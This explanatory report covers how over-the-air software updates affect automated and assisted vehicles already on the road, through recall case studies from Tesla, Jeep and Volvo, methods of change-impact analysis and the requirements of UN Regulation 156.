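# Software updates to automated vehicles already on the road: testing how systems affect one another and keeping drivers informed

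## What an update can change in a vehicle already on the road

A carmaker can replace a car's software after selling it. An over-the-air update delivers new software by mobile network or Wi-Fi, without a workshop visit. In a car that drives itself or helps its driver, an update can change how the car steers and brakes, where the automation will work, and what the screen shows the person in the driver's seat.

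According to Axios' *The hidden risks of remote software updates* (2018), most cars in 2018 stayed as they were when they left the dealer, apart from an occasional map or entertainment update. Tesla was the exception, having sent out hundreds of remote updates since 2012, including some to steering and braking. *Current Implementations of Over-the-Air Updates* (Bowden and Chandler, 2024) compares two recalls from 2022. Toyota recalled up to 458,110 vehicles because a logic fault kept the stability control from activating, and dealers installed the corrected software. Tesla fixed a heat-pump fault that impaired windscreen defrosting by sending new software to the cars remotely. Remote updates are faster, but no technician is there to confirm that the installation worked.

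### Who has to watch the road

How a software change affects people depends on who is driving. The usual scale of driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and the table follows its *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

| Level | What the feature does | What the person in the driver's seat must do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Warns, or assists for a moment | Drive | Automatic emergency braking |
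| 1 | Steers, or else brakes and accelerates | Drive, and supervise constantly | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Drive, and supervise constantly | Lane centring together with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | Take over when the feature requests it | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions | Nothing | Local driverless taxi |
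| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | Nothing | None yet on sale |

Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance. From Level 3 up, the car has an automated driving system, which does the whole driving task within set conditions. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, the human in a Level 3 car has no obligation to monitor the road while the feature is on.

How much of the driving a car does is a poor guide to its level. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive an entire city trip, including choosing lanes and handling junctions, but it is still Level 2 because the driver must watch throughout and be ready to take control. Waymo's driverless taxis are Level 4.

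SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns levels to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car may offer features at several levels. It defines the human's role by the system's design rather than by what people do in practice, so a driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control is still the driver. An update that makes a Level 2 feature much smoother therefore does not change the driver's duty to supervise it.

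### From the sensors to the brakes

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical design of an automated driving system as a chain of modules.

1. Sensors (cameras, radar and, on some vehicles, lidar, which measures distance by laser) collect raw data. The software combines these with a map to work out where the car is.
2. Perception detects an object, classifies it as a cyclist and estimates its position and speed.
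3. Prediction forecasts the cyclist's path over the next several seconds.
4. Planning computes a safe and comfortable path for the car, perhaps slower and further to one side.
5. Control converts that path into steering, throttle and braking commands, and the actuators, the devices that physically turn the wheels and apply the brakes, carry them out.

Engineers can replace one module without changing the others, which makes a modular design easy to debug. But each module depends on the previous one's output, and these connections are fragile. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), developers may tune perception to detection scores that are only weakly related to planning, and prediction may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use well. An update can therefore improve a module's score without improving the driving.

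Developers have responded to this problem with end-to-end systems, training one neural network on the whole task, from camera images to steering and acceleration. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla switched to this approach in 2024, when version 12 of Full Self-Driving replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Such a system has no separate perception module to swap, and a new version of the network may change any part of the driving.

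Waymo's design lies in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large trained model that also produces explicit lists of objects and road features, and a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the layer checks paths against physical constraints and traffic law. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo uses this check because even the best AI models hallucinate. He was arguing against competitors' designs, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. The checking layer may also not be fully separate from the main model, since the 2025 description lists signals for validating paths among that model's outputs. Retraining the model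 could then change some of what the layer receives.

Vehicles also have safety functions that act only for a moment. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is close, and stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. SAE International's standard does not count these as driving automation because they never take over the driving for a sustained period. In the same standard, however, SAE acknowledges that driving automation may share processors and code with other vehicle systems. Two functions that look separate on a diagram may therefore depend on the same component, and an update to it can affect both.

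### What the new software may contain

An update can alter any of the following, and often several at once:

- Code, the instructions that programmers write. Toyota's stability-control repair was a change of this sort.
- A trained model. Developers train the network again and ship new numerical weights, sometimes with the surrounding code untouched. Teslarati's *Tesla's two defunct flagship models are getting a big upgrade* (2026) describes a version of Full Self-Driving called v14 Lite, which Tesla compressed to roughly 15 percent of the original network's size to fit older onboard computers.
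- Settings, such as the speed profiles that determine how briskly the car drives. A follow-on build of v14 Lite let drivers start a trip from Park without confirming on the brake pedal.
- Maps. Waymo updates its maps continuously and uses them as one more input beside the sensors, so a vehicle with the same code and the same model can drive a street differently after a map change.
- Permitted operating conditions: the roads, speeds, weather and places in which the automation is meant to work. In Austin, Waymo began with a fenced-off service area and widened it as results came in. Widening the area exposes an unchanged model to streets it has not driven before.
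- Driver monitoring, the check that a supervising driver is paying attention. New software may change how soon a warning comes or what follows if the driver ignores it.
- Displays and controls. The update in Teslarati's *Tesla 2026 Spring Update drops 12 new features* (2026) redesigned the self-driving app and linked blind-spot warnings to the cabin's ambient lighting.

Many remote updates don't change any driving functions. Of the six 2022 models that Bowden and Chandler examined, the Subaru Outback received remote updates only for navigation and entertainment, and the Chevrolet Bolt only for its entertainment system.

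### Where the learning happens

People often say that automated vehicles learn from experience, which could mean two different things. Each vehicle might adjust its own driving model as it drives. Two initially identical cars would then come to drive differently, and an engineer could learn little about one by testing the other. Alternatively, the vehicles might send data to the developer, who retrains the model centrally, tests it, and sends it out as a release, which is one fixed, numbered version of the software. Every car that installs the release gets the same model.

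By Waymo's own account, a program called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records. The company then generates better alternatives to those events, trains the model on them and tests the result in simulation. The new version goes to the vehicles only if Waymo's safety process finds no unreasonable risk. The full-size models are too large to run on board, so engineers train a smaller network to reproduce the large one's behaviour, a step called distillation. The cars do not alter their own driving models at any point in this process. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the same cycle for large driving models in general: developers select useful fleet data, retrain the model, distil it and deploy it.

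This evidence comes from company descriptions and from researchers who relied largely on public material, and no outside audit supports it. It is consistent with what owners can observe, which is that numbered releases arrive at intervals. Waymo's software, which the company describes as constantly improving, improves through successive releases. Between releases, the model in a given car does not change, though its maps may.

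Central release gives testers a fixed version to examine, but any fault they miss reaches every car that installs it. Retraining also has its own side effects, which need separate treatment.

### One fleet, many configurations

A configuration is the particular set of hardware, software versions and settings in one vehicle. Even a single maker's fleet has a great many configurations, partly because each car contains so many computers. Bowden and Chandler give 100 to 150 electronic control units, small computers that each run some part of the vehicle, with up to 100 million lines of code between them. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 70 to 150 units.

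If a maker offers ten independent updates and lets owners accept or refuse each one, its fleet could contain 2¹⁰, or 1,024, software combinations, before counting differences in hardware. Makers who bundle all updates into one release have fewer combinations, but some owners will still be running older releases, and each release may run on every hardware variant. Bombarda and colleagues, several of whom work at General Motors, conclude that engineers cannot always validate an update across all possible configurations.

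Owners can fall behind on updates. In Bowden and Chandler's comparison, owners of four of the six models could switch automatic updates off, and the Chevrolet came with automatic downloads off by default. Owners of all six could ignore an update indefinitely. Ford was issuing two to seven updates a month and BMW about one a quarter. Bowden and Chandler found a gap in the research on how people apply updates to their cars, so it is unclear how many owners fall behind, or by how much.

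Tesla cars on the road at the same time can run different software. Owners can choose an "Advanced" setting, which brings more releases and brings them sooner, or a "Standard" one, according to Tesla's *Software Updates* guidance. The software also depends on the car's computer. Model 3 and Model Y cars with the older computer began to receive v14 Lite in late June 2026. Teslarati reported that Model S and Model X cars with the same computer were still waiting in September, while newer cars ran the full-size version. In its *Feature Availability Statement*, Tesla warns owners that their car may not operate exactly as the manual describes, depending on region, configuration, purchased options and software.

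A driverless taxi operator can update its vehicles more easily because it controls them and no private owner can postpone an installation. Its fleet may still include several generations of hardware.

### A test result belongs to a release

In May 2018 Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, published its road test of the Tesla Model 3. From 60 mph the car needed 152 feet to stop, 7 feet more than a Ford F-150 pickup, and the testers withheld their recommendation. About a week later Tesla sent out new software for the antilock brakes. The testers installed it, measured 133 feet in a repeat test, and recommended the car.

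The update shortens the stopping distance from 60 mph by 19 feet, from 152 to 133. At the point where the updated car has stopped, a car on the old software is still moving at about 21 mph. This assumes constant braking force, under which the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered, so the remaining speed is 60 × √(1 − 133/152).

Tesla's spokeswoman attributed the gain to antilock software that the company had adapted to variations in brake use and in the environment. Fortune (2018) reported a narrower promise from Elon Musk, an improvement of about 20 feet for repeated heavy braking. The retest shows that the stopping distance of a car already on the road changed after a download, by enough to reverse a published verdict. The 152-foot stopping distance no longer applied to the Model 3 after the next release, which Electrek identified as 2018.18.13. A useful test record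 therefore names the release and the hardware as well as the model.

Consumer Reports also found that the touchscreen controls for the mirrors and steering wheel now worked differently. A driver who had heard only about the brakes would not have expected those changes.

### Who needs to know

The first people to consider are drivers who supervise the automation, because they must judge when to intervene. If automatic installation is on, a Tesla parked at home installs its update at 2 a.m. In its *Software Updates* guidance, Tesla asks owners to read the release notes on the touchscreen afterwards, but the next driver may be someone else in the household. Ford installs some updates while the car is moving, without asking permission, and notifies the owner when they are complete.

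Driving instructors, dealership staff and company trainers need the same information, because they teach what the system could handle in the release they last used. Safety drivers, the employees who ride in a vehicle under trial to step in if it makes a mistake, need it too. Tesla put such staff in the passenger seat when it opened its Austin taxi pilot in June 2025.

A driverless taxi has no driver to inform, but remote staff monitor the vehicles or help them out of difficulty. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) records that this work had become common enough by 2021 for the editors of SAE's driving automation standard to define terms for it. If an update changes how a vehicle handles a blocked lane, it may also change when the vehicle calls for help and what the remote worker should advise.

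Regulators need to know what an update changes because they may have judged the vehicle on evidence from an earlier release. Axios pointed out in 2018 that a car can gain new layers of automation through a series of updates, long after any official examined the version that left the factory.

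## How an update to one system disturbs another

When several functions share a component, updating one of them can cause a feature interaction, which is behaviour that appears only when two or more functions run together. This can happen in a car that has run without trouble for years.

The best public evidence comes from recalls. A carmaker that finds a safety defect in cars sold in the United States must report it to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report has fields for the defect, its cause, the remedy and the sequence of events. Carmakers write these reports themselves, and the level of detail varies widely. For example, Tesla traced one fault from a chip to the brakes, while the maker of Jeep left the cause field empty in a report.

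### Tesla's false emergency braking

In October 2021 Tesla was trying out Full Self-Driving Beta, an unfinished version of its driver assistance, with a limited group of owners. Version 10.3 of the beta reached their cars in release 2021.36.5.2. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which covered 11,704 vehicles, the company set out how that release led to false alarms:

1. The new software introduced a break in communication between two onboard chips. It occurred as the car woke from Sentry Mode, in which a parked car watches its surroundings through its cameras, or from Summon Standby Mode, in which it stays ready to drive to its owner. In these modes one of the chips is in a low-power state.
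2. The neural networks that process video on that chip could then run less consistently than Tesla expected.
3. With other vehicles nearby, the networks could produce negative velocities for them.
4. These velocities could trigger the forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking when there was no danger.

Tesla did not define "negative velocity", but it probably means that a car ahead appeared to be moving towards the Tesla. Suppose both cars are travelling at 65 mph, about 29 metres per second, and are 40 metres apart. The gap is constant, so they are not on course to collide. If the software gives the car ahead a velocity of −5 metres per second, the cars would seem to be closing at 34 metres per second and 1.2 seconds from a collision. An emergency braking system that was working correctly would brake in response. Tesla blamed the communication between the chips and mentioned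 no change to the emergency braking.

Internal testers had already found a different fault, Elon Musk wrote, as reported by Teixeira and Jin (2021). It was a regression in some left turns at traffic lights, meaning that the car handled them worse after the update than before. The table draws on Tesla's chronology, Musk's posts, and owners' accounts in *Tesla rolls back FSD Beta V10.3 after early issues discovered by testers*, published by the enthusiast site Drive Tesla Canada.

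| October 2021 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Saturday 23 | Musk announces the left-turn regression and a probable delay of one day |
| Late Saturday | Tesla sends out 2021.36.5.2 after all |
| Sunday 24, morning | Customers begin to report false warnings and braking |
| Within hours | Tesla cancels the release on cars that have not installed it. On affected cars it disables collision warning and emergency braking, restores an earlier version, or does both |
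| Sunday, 12:20 p.m. Pacific time | Several owners say that the older release waiting to install on their cars has disappeared |
| Sunday evening | Engineers can reproduce the fault at will, have found its cause and have written a corrected release, 2021.36.5.3 |
| Sunday night | Engineering and quality teams test the correction and cannot make the fault recur |
| Monday 25, morning | Tesla begins sending out 2021.36.5.3 and switches both safety functions back on in cars that have installed it |
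| Tuesday 26 | Tesla decides to treat the correction as a recall |

The stopgap of disabling emergency braking prevented false braking, which exposed a Tesla to a rear-end collision, but it left the driver without automatic help if a real collision was imminent. This was probably reasonable for a few hours, since drivers were reporting repeated false alarms and any one car seldom needs emergency braking. It is harder to justify the longer the function stays off. Tesla did not disclose how many cars it did this to or for how long, though none of them could have had the functions back before Monday morning.

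Drivers also needed to know about the change, but many owners posted that Tesla had not told them and that they had found it by scrolling through the car's menus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s handling of braking bug in public self-driving test raises alarms*.

Restoring older software also caused problems. Musk announced a return to version 10.2 of the beta, but Drive Tesla Canada reported that cars were receiving 2021.36.5.1, an ordinary release without the beta. Tesla sent it over the mobile network even to cars with no Wi-Fi connection. Some drivers could not engage basic Autopilot either, and Digital Trends' *Tesla pulls latest Full Self-Driving beta less than a day after release* mentions complaints that the Autosteer option had vanished. A driver that Sunday could have encountered false braking, a missing steering function, or a car that seemed normal but had no emergency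 braking.

Musk defended the public trial by saying that internal testers cannot cover all hardware configurations in all conditions. That is true in general, but it is a weak explanation for missing this fault. Tesla estimated that every car running the release had the defect, across four models built between 2017 and 2021. The trigger was waking from Sentry Mode, a parking mode that owners use routinely. A test that began from that mode had a good chance of finding the defect, though a test drive that began with the car fully awake could have missed it.

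By 29 October all but 17 of the cars had the correction. The amended version of Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed in December, raised the number of vehicles to 11,728 and recorded 39 customer reports that were or might be related to the fault, about one for every 300 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. By 12 November every car had the corrected release or a later one.

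### Jeep's loss of drive power

On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep sent an over-the-air update to some of its Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. By the end of the weekend, owners were describing losing power on the road and having their vehicles towed to the dealership, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*.

The update was for the telematics box module, which handles the vehicle's wireless connection. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), from Jeep's manufacturer FCA US, says that after the update, communication between that module and the hybrid control processor could be incomplete, the processor could reset, and a moving vehicle could lose drive power. WardsAuto describes the hybrid control processor as the central computer of the 4xe models. The recall covered 24,238 vehicles.

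FCA US opened its safety investigation on 14 October. NHTSA telephoned the same day to say it had received more than 200 complaints. The company's files for 10 to 14 October held 111 customer assistance records, 69 field reports and 55 other service records that might relate to the fault. FCA US knew of no accidents or injuries, and on 16 October it concluded that the vehicles had a safety defect.

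FCA US wrote "None" in the field for any warning that drivers might get. Owners did see many warnings, but apparently only after the power had gone. In the accounts collected in Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update*, Jeeps lost power, a set of dashboard lights came on and the vehicles stopped. Drivers saw a message to shift into park, and the vehicle then would not go back into drive. Some owners said this happened on a motorway.

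There is good evidence that the update was responsible. Hurd (2025) reported in *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* that returning to the previous software fixed the problem. A Canadian recall notice for 1,707 vehicles, reproduced by The Car Guide (2025), also lists the telematics update as the possible cause of the reset.

FCA US did not explain what made the communication incomplete, or why the powertrain processor reset when the telematics module failed to complete an exchange. If the processor could have kept running without the module, owners might have lost only their data connection. FCA US described its interim fix as an update to "the backend policy", without saying what the policy controlled. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it mailed interim letters on 20 November, according to *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025).

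### Volvo's loss of braking

Volvo's brake fault began with a software update meant to fix the rear-view camera. In spring 2025 the company recalled 413,151 cars in the United States because the camera image might not appear when the driver reversed. Volvo's *Recall R10320 WAM Upgrade* (2025) lists the corrective software as version 3.5.14.

On 13 May Volvo received its first report of a much more dangerous problem. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), the problem arose in "B" mode in plug-in hybrids and One Pedal Drive in battery-electric cars. In both modes, the electric motor slows the car when the driver lifts off the accelerator (regenerative braking), and the hydraulic brakes should remain available. But if the car coasted downhill for at least 90 seconds without the driver touching the brake pedal, pressing the pedal afterwards might produce no brake pressure.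 NHTSA's warning to owners puts the time at 100 seconds.

Drivers got no warning beforehand. Volvo said the fault also affected brake support functions, so drivers could not count on those as a backup. The company knew of three accidents, none with injuries.

In its report, Volvo attributed the defect to a faulty change to the brake control module's software and did not mention the camera. But NHTSA traced the defect to the over-the-air remedy for the camera recall. The camera bulletin and Volvo's *Recall R10329 BCM2 Software* (2025) list the same part numbers for both repairs, under the name "Total Upgrade". Volvo therefore seems to have packaged the camera correction with software for other modules, including the brake control module.

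Only some configurations were vulnerable. The brake recall covered 11,469 vehicles in the United States: certain hybrid and electric cars from model years 2025 and 2026, and cars from 2020 to 2024 that had received a replacement brake control module. By mid-July, according to Volvo's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V282* (2026), 135,417 cars had received the camera remedy. The brake recall includes some model years that the camera recall does not, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but most cars that received the camera repair were evidently not at risk. An engineer who tested the new release on a 2022 car with its original brake module would not have seen the fault, even on a long hill.

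The fault was also hard to trigger. At 30 mph, a driver would have to coast downhill for three quarters of a mile to reach 90 seconds, without touching the brake pedal. Volvo reproduced the failure in its own tests on 11 June, 29 days after the first report, whereas Tesla had needed less than a day. Volvo then moved quickly, deciding on a safety notice the next day and launching a recall on 16 June, with version 3.6.4 as the correction.

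Volvo told drivers to avoid the two modes until the software was ready, according to its *Recall R10329* (2025). Dealers could not deliver affected cars in the meantime. The warning left every safety function switched on, unlike Tesla's measure, but it protected only drivers who saw it and acted on it. On 15 July about 1,000 of the cars still lacked the correction.

### Four ways for the disturbance to spread

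None of the three companies published its logs, so outside engineers have to infer the likely entries from how each fault works, which is itself sometimes uncertain.

Tesla's case is the clearest example of an update disturbing another system through shared timing and power states. A function that uses another's output depends on receiving it at regular intervals. If one chip is still leaving sleep mode, or new software takes longer to run, the data may arrive late or in bursts. A program that estimates speed from the change in position between two video frames can then produce large errors. If the frames arrive in reverse order, for example, a car moving forward appears to be moving backward. Tesla did not disclose whether this caused its negative velocities.

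An update can also cause problems when two functions command the same actuator. The driver's pedal, adaptive cruise control and emergency braking can all request braking, and software selects which request the brakes follow. If the driver requests a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and cruise control requests 2, a rule that selects the strongest request brakes the car at 6. If an update changes the rule to select the latest request, a cruise-control message that arrives just after the driver's could reduce the braking to 2. No recall report here confirms such a conflict. Volvo's comes closest, because the motor and the hydraulic brakes both slow the car and the failure appeared only in modes that rely heavily on the motor. But an ordinary coding error in the brake module could equally have caused the failure.

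Mismatched versions cause trouble when two modules interpret the same message differently. If one module starts sending speed in metres per second and another still treats the figure as kilometres per hour, the second module will register a car travelling at 50 km/h as travelling at 14 km/h. The Jeep failure looks like a mismatch, since the update changed one module, another reset, and restoring the old software fixed the problem. However, FCA US has not confirmed that the versions were incompatible, and a bug in the new telematics software would produce the same pattern. Volvo had a related problem with hardware, in which the same release was harmless or dangerous depending on which brake module the car had.

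Two modules can also use the same format and still fail, because one relies on the other's old behaviour. Tesla's emergency braking relied on steady velocity estimates, and Jeep's hybrid processor relied on a complete exchange with the telematics module. Reviewers of the changes can easily miss such faults, because the function that fails may not have changed. These faults also overlap with the other mechanisms. Tesla's began with a power state and ended with a braking function that acted on bad data.

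| Mechanism | What the driver would notice | What an engineer would expect in the logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared timing or power states | A fault that comes and goes, often soon after the car wakes | A wake-up event, then missing or unevenly spaced messages, then implausible values such as a sudden negative velocity |
| Two functions commanding one actuator | Braking or steering that is jerky, weak or absent in one mode and normal in another | Two requests at the same moment, and an actuator response that follows the wrong one |
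| Mismatched versions | Warning lights or a lost function soon after installation, in some cars of a model and not in others | An untested combination of version numbers, with rejected messages or failed exchanges between modules |
| Reliance on old behaviour | A change in a function that the release notes did not mention | A reset or false activation in a module whose software is unchanged, just after unusual input from an updated one |

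In the Volvo, the plainest record would be a pressed brake pedal with no rise in hydraulic pressure.

Cars store fault codes that correspond to some of these entries, but a code seldom identifies the cause. Jeep's *Technical Service Bulletin 08-128-25 REV. B*, for the electric Wagoneer S, includes codes for a module reset and for a failed identity check between modules. Jeep's *Technical Service Bulletin 08-004-26*, for the Wrangler 4xe, includes "Vehicle Configuration Mismatch" in the driver-assistance module. This code can appear after someone fits different tyres, so it doesn't by itself indicate a bad update. To connect a code with an update, an engineer also needs the installation date and the software version of every module involved.

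### New defects and old ones

An over-the-air recall may fix a defect that the car has had since it left the factory or one that an earlier update introduced. Readers cannot tell which from the word "software" in a recall notice alone.

Faults with different causes can easily look the same to someone who considers only the symptoms. About a month before the Wrangler update, Chrysler recalled 91,787 Jeep Grand Cherokee plug-in hybrids that could also lose drive power. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the error was in the hybrid control processor's own software. The Wrangler's processor, by contrast, reset after an update to a different module.

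Build dates are also a poor guide to when a vehicle acquired a defect. The Wrangler recall lists vehicles built from February 2023 to June 2025, but they became liable to the fault only when they installed the update. FCA US identified them from its update records, and Tesla used its release records in the same way. Tesla also stated that it had never installed 2021.36.5.2 on new cars in production, so cars could have acquired the defect only through the update. Volvo, by contrast, defined its camera recall by the production dates of cars with a particular infotainment system, as one would for a fault present from the start.

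After further customer complaints about that older camera fault, Volvo began a new investigation in July 2025 and recalled all 413,151 cars again, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V908* (2026). By early January 2026, 381,641 of them had received the first remedy and now needed another. The spring 2025 release had thus introduced a brake defect in some cars without permanently fixing the camera defect it was meant to repair.

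Restoring the previous software is a strong test of whether an update introduced a fault, but it can also bring back whatever problem the update fixed. Jeep could do this with little downside because, as Hurd noted, the telematics update did not fix anything critical. Returning a Volvo to version 3.4.5 would presumably have restored its brakes but made it subject to the camera recall again. Volvo instead fixed the brakes with a newer release, so drivers had to wait while engineers wrote it.

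## Working out what an update affects and whether approval must be renewed

Before releasing an update, engineers can carry out a change-impact analysis, a study of what else in the vehicle depends on the part they are changing. The results determine which tests they run, whom they consult and whether they need an authority's approval. The work usually goes in this order:

1. Describe the change. "Improved camera processing" is too vague to analyse. A usable description gives the old and new versions, the hardware that will run them and every measurable difference in behaviour, including timing, memory use and start-up.
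2. List the functions that read the changed component's outputs, and those that share its processor, memory, network, power supply or actuators.
3. Find the hazards. For each function on the list, engineers work out what it would do with late, missing or different data, and whether that could hurt anyone.
4. Mark the parts of the safety case that no longer hold. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An update can break an assumption in the argument or make a test result out of date.
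5. Decide what to test and whom to ask. The people to ask may include the supplier of another module, the staff who train safety drivers and the authority that approved the vehicle.

Engineers often have to revise their list of functions, because studying a hazard can reveal one they left out. The description of the change is also easy to get wrong. Tesla unintentionally broke the communication between two chips in October 2021, so a review of the intended changes alone would have missed the cause of the false braking. Engineers need to measure how the new release differs from the old one as well as read the programmers' account of it.

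### A camera that runs 40 milliseconds late

Suppose a car with driver assistance receives new camera software. The images are clearer at night, but each one takes 40 milliseconds longer to arrive. The planner has not changed and still allows for images that are 100 milliseconds old, but they are now 140 milliseconds old.

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car travels 1.2 metres in the extra 0.04 seconds, so a stationary obstacle is 1.2 metres closer than the planner calculates. For moving objects, the error depends on how fast the gap is closing. It is 2.4 metres for an oncoming car also travelling at 30 metres per second, but zero for a car ahead travelling at the same speed, so a test drive in steady motorway traffic could easily fail to reveal the problem.

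| Function in the invented car | Connection to the camera software | Effect of the delay | Review needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Reads the images | Object positions are 40 ms older. If the software records when an image arrived and not when the camera took it, later modules cannot correct for this | Yes, first |
| Combining camera and radar | Compares positions from both | The camera places a stationary object 1.2 m further away than the radar does, and the software may register two objects | Yes |
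| Path planning | Reads object positions | Gaps to stationary objects are 1.2 m shorter than assumed | Yes |
| Automatic emergency braking | Reads object positions | Braking starts 1.2 m later | Yes |
| Lane centring | Reads lane markings | Steering corrections come late, and the car may weave | Yes |
| Driver monitoring | Has its own cabin camera but shares the processor | None from the road images, but it may get less processor time | Yes, for timing |
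| Reversing display | Shows the images | The view is 6 cm out of date at 1.5 m/s | A brief check |
| Stability control | Uses wheel-speed and rotation sensors and its own processor | None expected | Only to confirm that it is separate |

The delay in emergency braking adds 1.2 metres to the stopping distance. If a car braking at 8 metres per second squared would have stopped just short of an obstacle under the old release, it would hit the obstacle under the new one at √(2 × 8 × 1.2), or about 4.4 metres per second (16 km/h).

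Delay affects lane centring differently, because the system continually measures the car's position in the lane and corrects it. If the car sways from side to side once a second, a 40-millisecond delay is 4 percent of the cycle, or about 14 degrees of phase. If the controller has little margin for delay, its corrections can then make the sway worse, which an engineer who looked only at distances would miss.

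The team could speed up the camera software or have the planner project each object's position forward by another 40 milliseconds. Changing the planner would itself be an update, and cars that received it without the new camera software would overcorrect. The team would have to release the two together or make the planner check which camera version the car has.

### Three methods of analysis

Dependency tracing follows the connections from the changed component to everything downstream. Engineers trace these connections through the code, the lists of messages that modules exchange and the links between requirements. Software tools can do much of the searching. In the camera example, a trace would quickly find perception, planning, emergency braking and lane centring. It would find driver monitoring only if the records also showed which functions share a processor.

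A trace shows that a connection exists, but not whether it is dangerous. In the Jeep Wrangler, tracing messages should have revealed the link between the telematics module and the hybrid control processor, but it would not have predicted that an incomplete exchange could reset the processor. Tracing also misses connections outside the software. For example, Volvo's electric motor and hydraulic brakes both slow the car, whether or not their controllers exchange a particular message. In an end-to-end system, almost every input to the network can influence every output, so tracing adds little information once it reaches the network.

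System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method from the idea that accidents often result from poor control even when no component has broken. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what issues commands, and what information each controller receives in return. For every command they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

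- The controller does not give it when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it causes a hazard.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command. For the camera update, one unsafe command is "the planner commands braking too late for a stationary obstacle", and old images are one possible cause. The analysis would identify this hazard even if every component worked as its designers specified.

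STPA can also treat the driver as a controller. If the clearer night images make the car steer more smoothly after dark, and a driver starts to look away for longer, the driver's command to brake may come too late. Tracing software messages would not reveal this, because the message lists do not include the driver.

STPA's weaknesses are the time it takes and its dependence on the analysts. If they leave a connection out of their diagram, their results will probably omit it too. In Volvo's case, STPA would have led analysts to consider a driver pressing the brake pedal and getting no hydraulic pressure, but they would have needed to examine the code or run tests to find that the failure appeared only after a long coast downhill. Engineers who reuse an old STPA for an update and revise only the parts near the change save time but carry over any earlier omissions.

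Assurance-case change analysis starts from the existing argument that the car is safe. (An assurance case is the general term for such an argument, and a safety case is one about safety.) Tim Kelly and John McDermid, of the University of York, described a method for this around 2000. Engineers find the claims, assumptions and evidence that a change challenges, follow the damage up through the argument, and then repair it. For the invented car, part of the argument might run as follows:

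- Claim: the car can stop for a stationary obstacle at 30 metres per second.
- Assumption: images are no more than 100 milliseconds old when the planner receives them.
- Evidence: 200 braking tests on the previous release.

The update breaks the assumption, so the 200 tests no longer support the claim for the new release. The test of whether the brakes can produce the required force still counts, because the update did not affect it. Of the three methods, this one most directly determines which old evidence engineers may keep. But if nobody wrote down the 100-millisecond assumption, the case will appear intact. The evidence must also cover the right configuration, as Volvo's brake fault showed.

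For an update that affects steering or braking, a sensible team would use all three methods. It would first run a trace to find the connected functions, then use STPA to find which of those are dangerous, and then check the safety case to see what needs fresh evidence. For a change to the radio, a trace may be enough if it shows that the radio is separate from the driving functions. Even careful analysis misses some interactions, so testing is needed to find them, and choosing which earlier tests to repeat is a separate problem.

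### What UN Regulation 156 requires

Countries that use type approval legally require much of this work. In these countries, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes international rules for such approvals, with separate regulations for steering, braking and other systems. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) covers software updates and entered into force in January 2021. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists 61 contracting parties on its page *UN Regulation No. 156*.

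The regulation began to apply in stages in the European Union. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the United Kingdom's Vehicle Certification Agency, it applied from July 2022 to new whole-vehicle approvals if the maker sent out updates after registration that affected approved characteristics. From July 2024 it applied to new whole-vehicle approvals generally. Since July 2026 it has also applied to new complete vehicles whose makers send out such updates, including those of older types.

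A maker first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare and deliver updates. The certificate lasts up to three years, and its expiry does not cancel existing vehicle approvals. The approval authority may check compliance at any time and may withdraw the certificate. The authority or its testing body also tests a vehicle to verify that the maker has put its documented measures into practice.

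The regulation requires the maker to have procedures for five judgments that correspond closely to a change-impact analysis:

- which other systems the updated system depends on or affects
- whether the update is compatible with the last known hardware and software of each target vehicle
- whether it affects any type-approved system, including the parameters that define that system
- whether it adds, alters or enables functions that were absent or switched off at approval, and whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle
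- whether it affects any other system that the vehicle needs for safe and continued operation

For every update, the maker must record the update's purpose, which systems it may affect and which of those have type approval. The maker must also record whether the update affects those systems' compliance or approval parameters, whether the maker sought approval, and how and under what conditions the update may run. The maker must confirm in the record that installation will be safe and secure, and that the update passed verification (checks that the software meets its specification) and validation (checks that it suits its intended use). Makers must also be able to inform vehicle users about updates.

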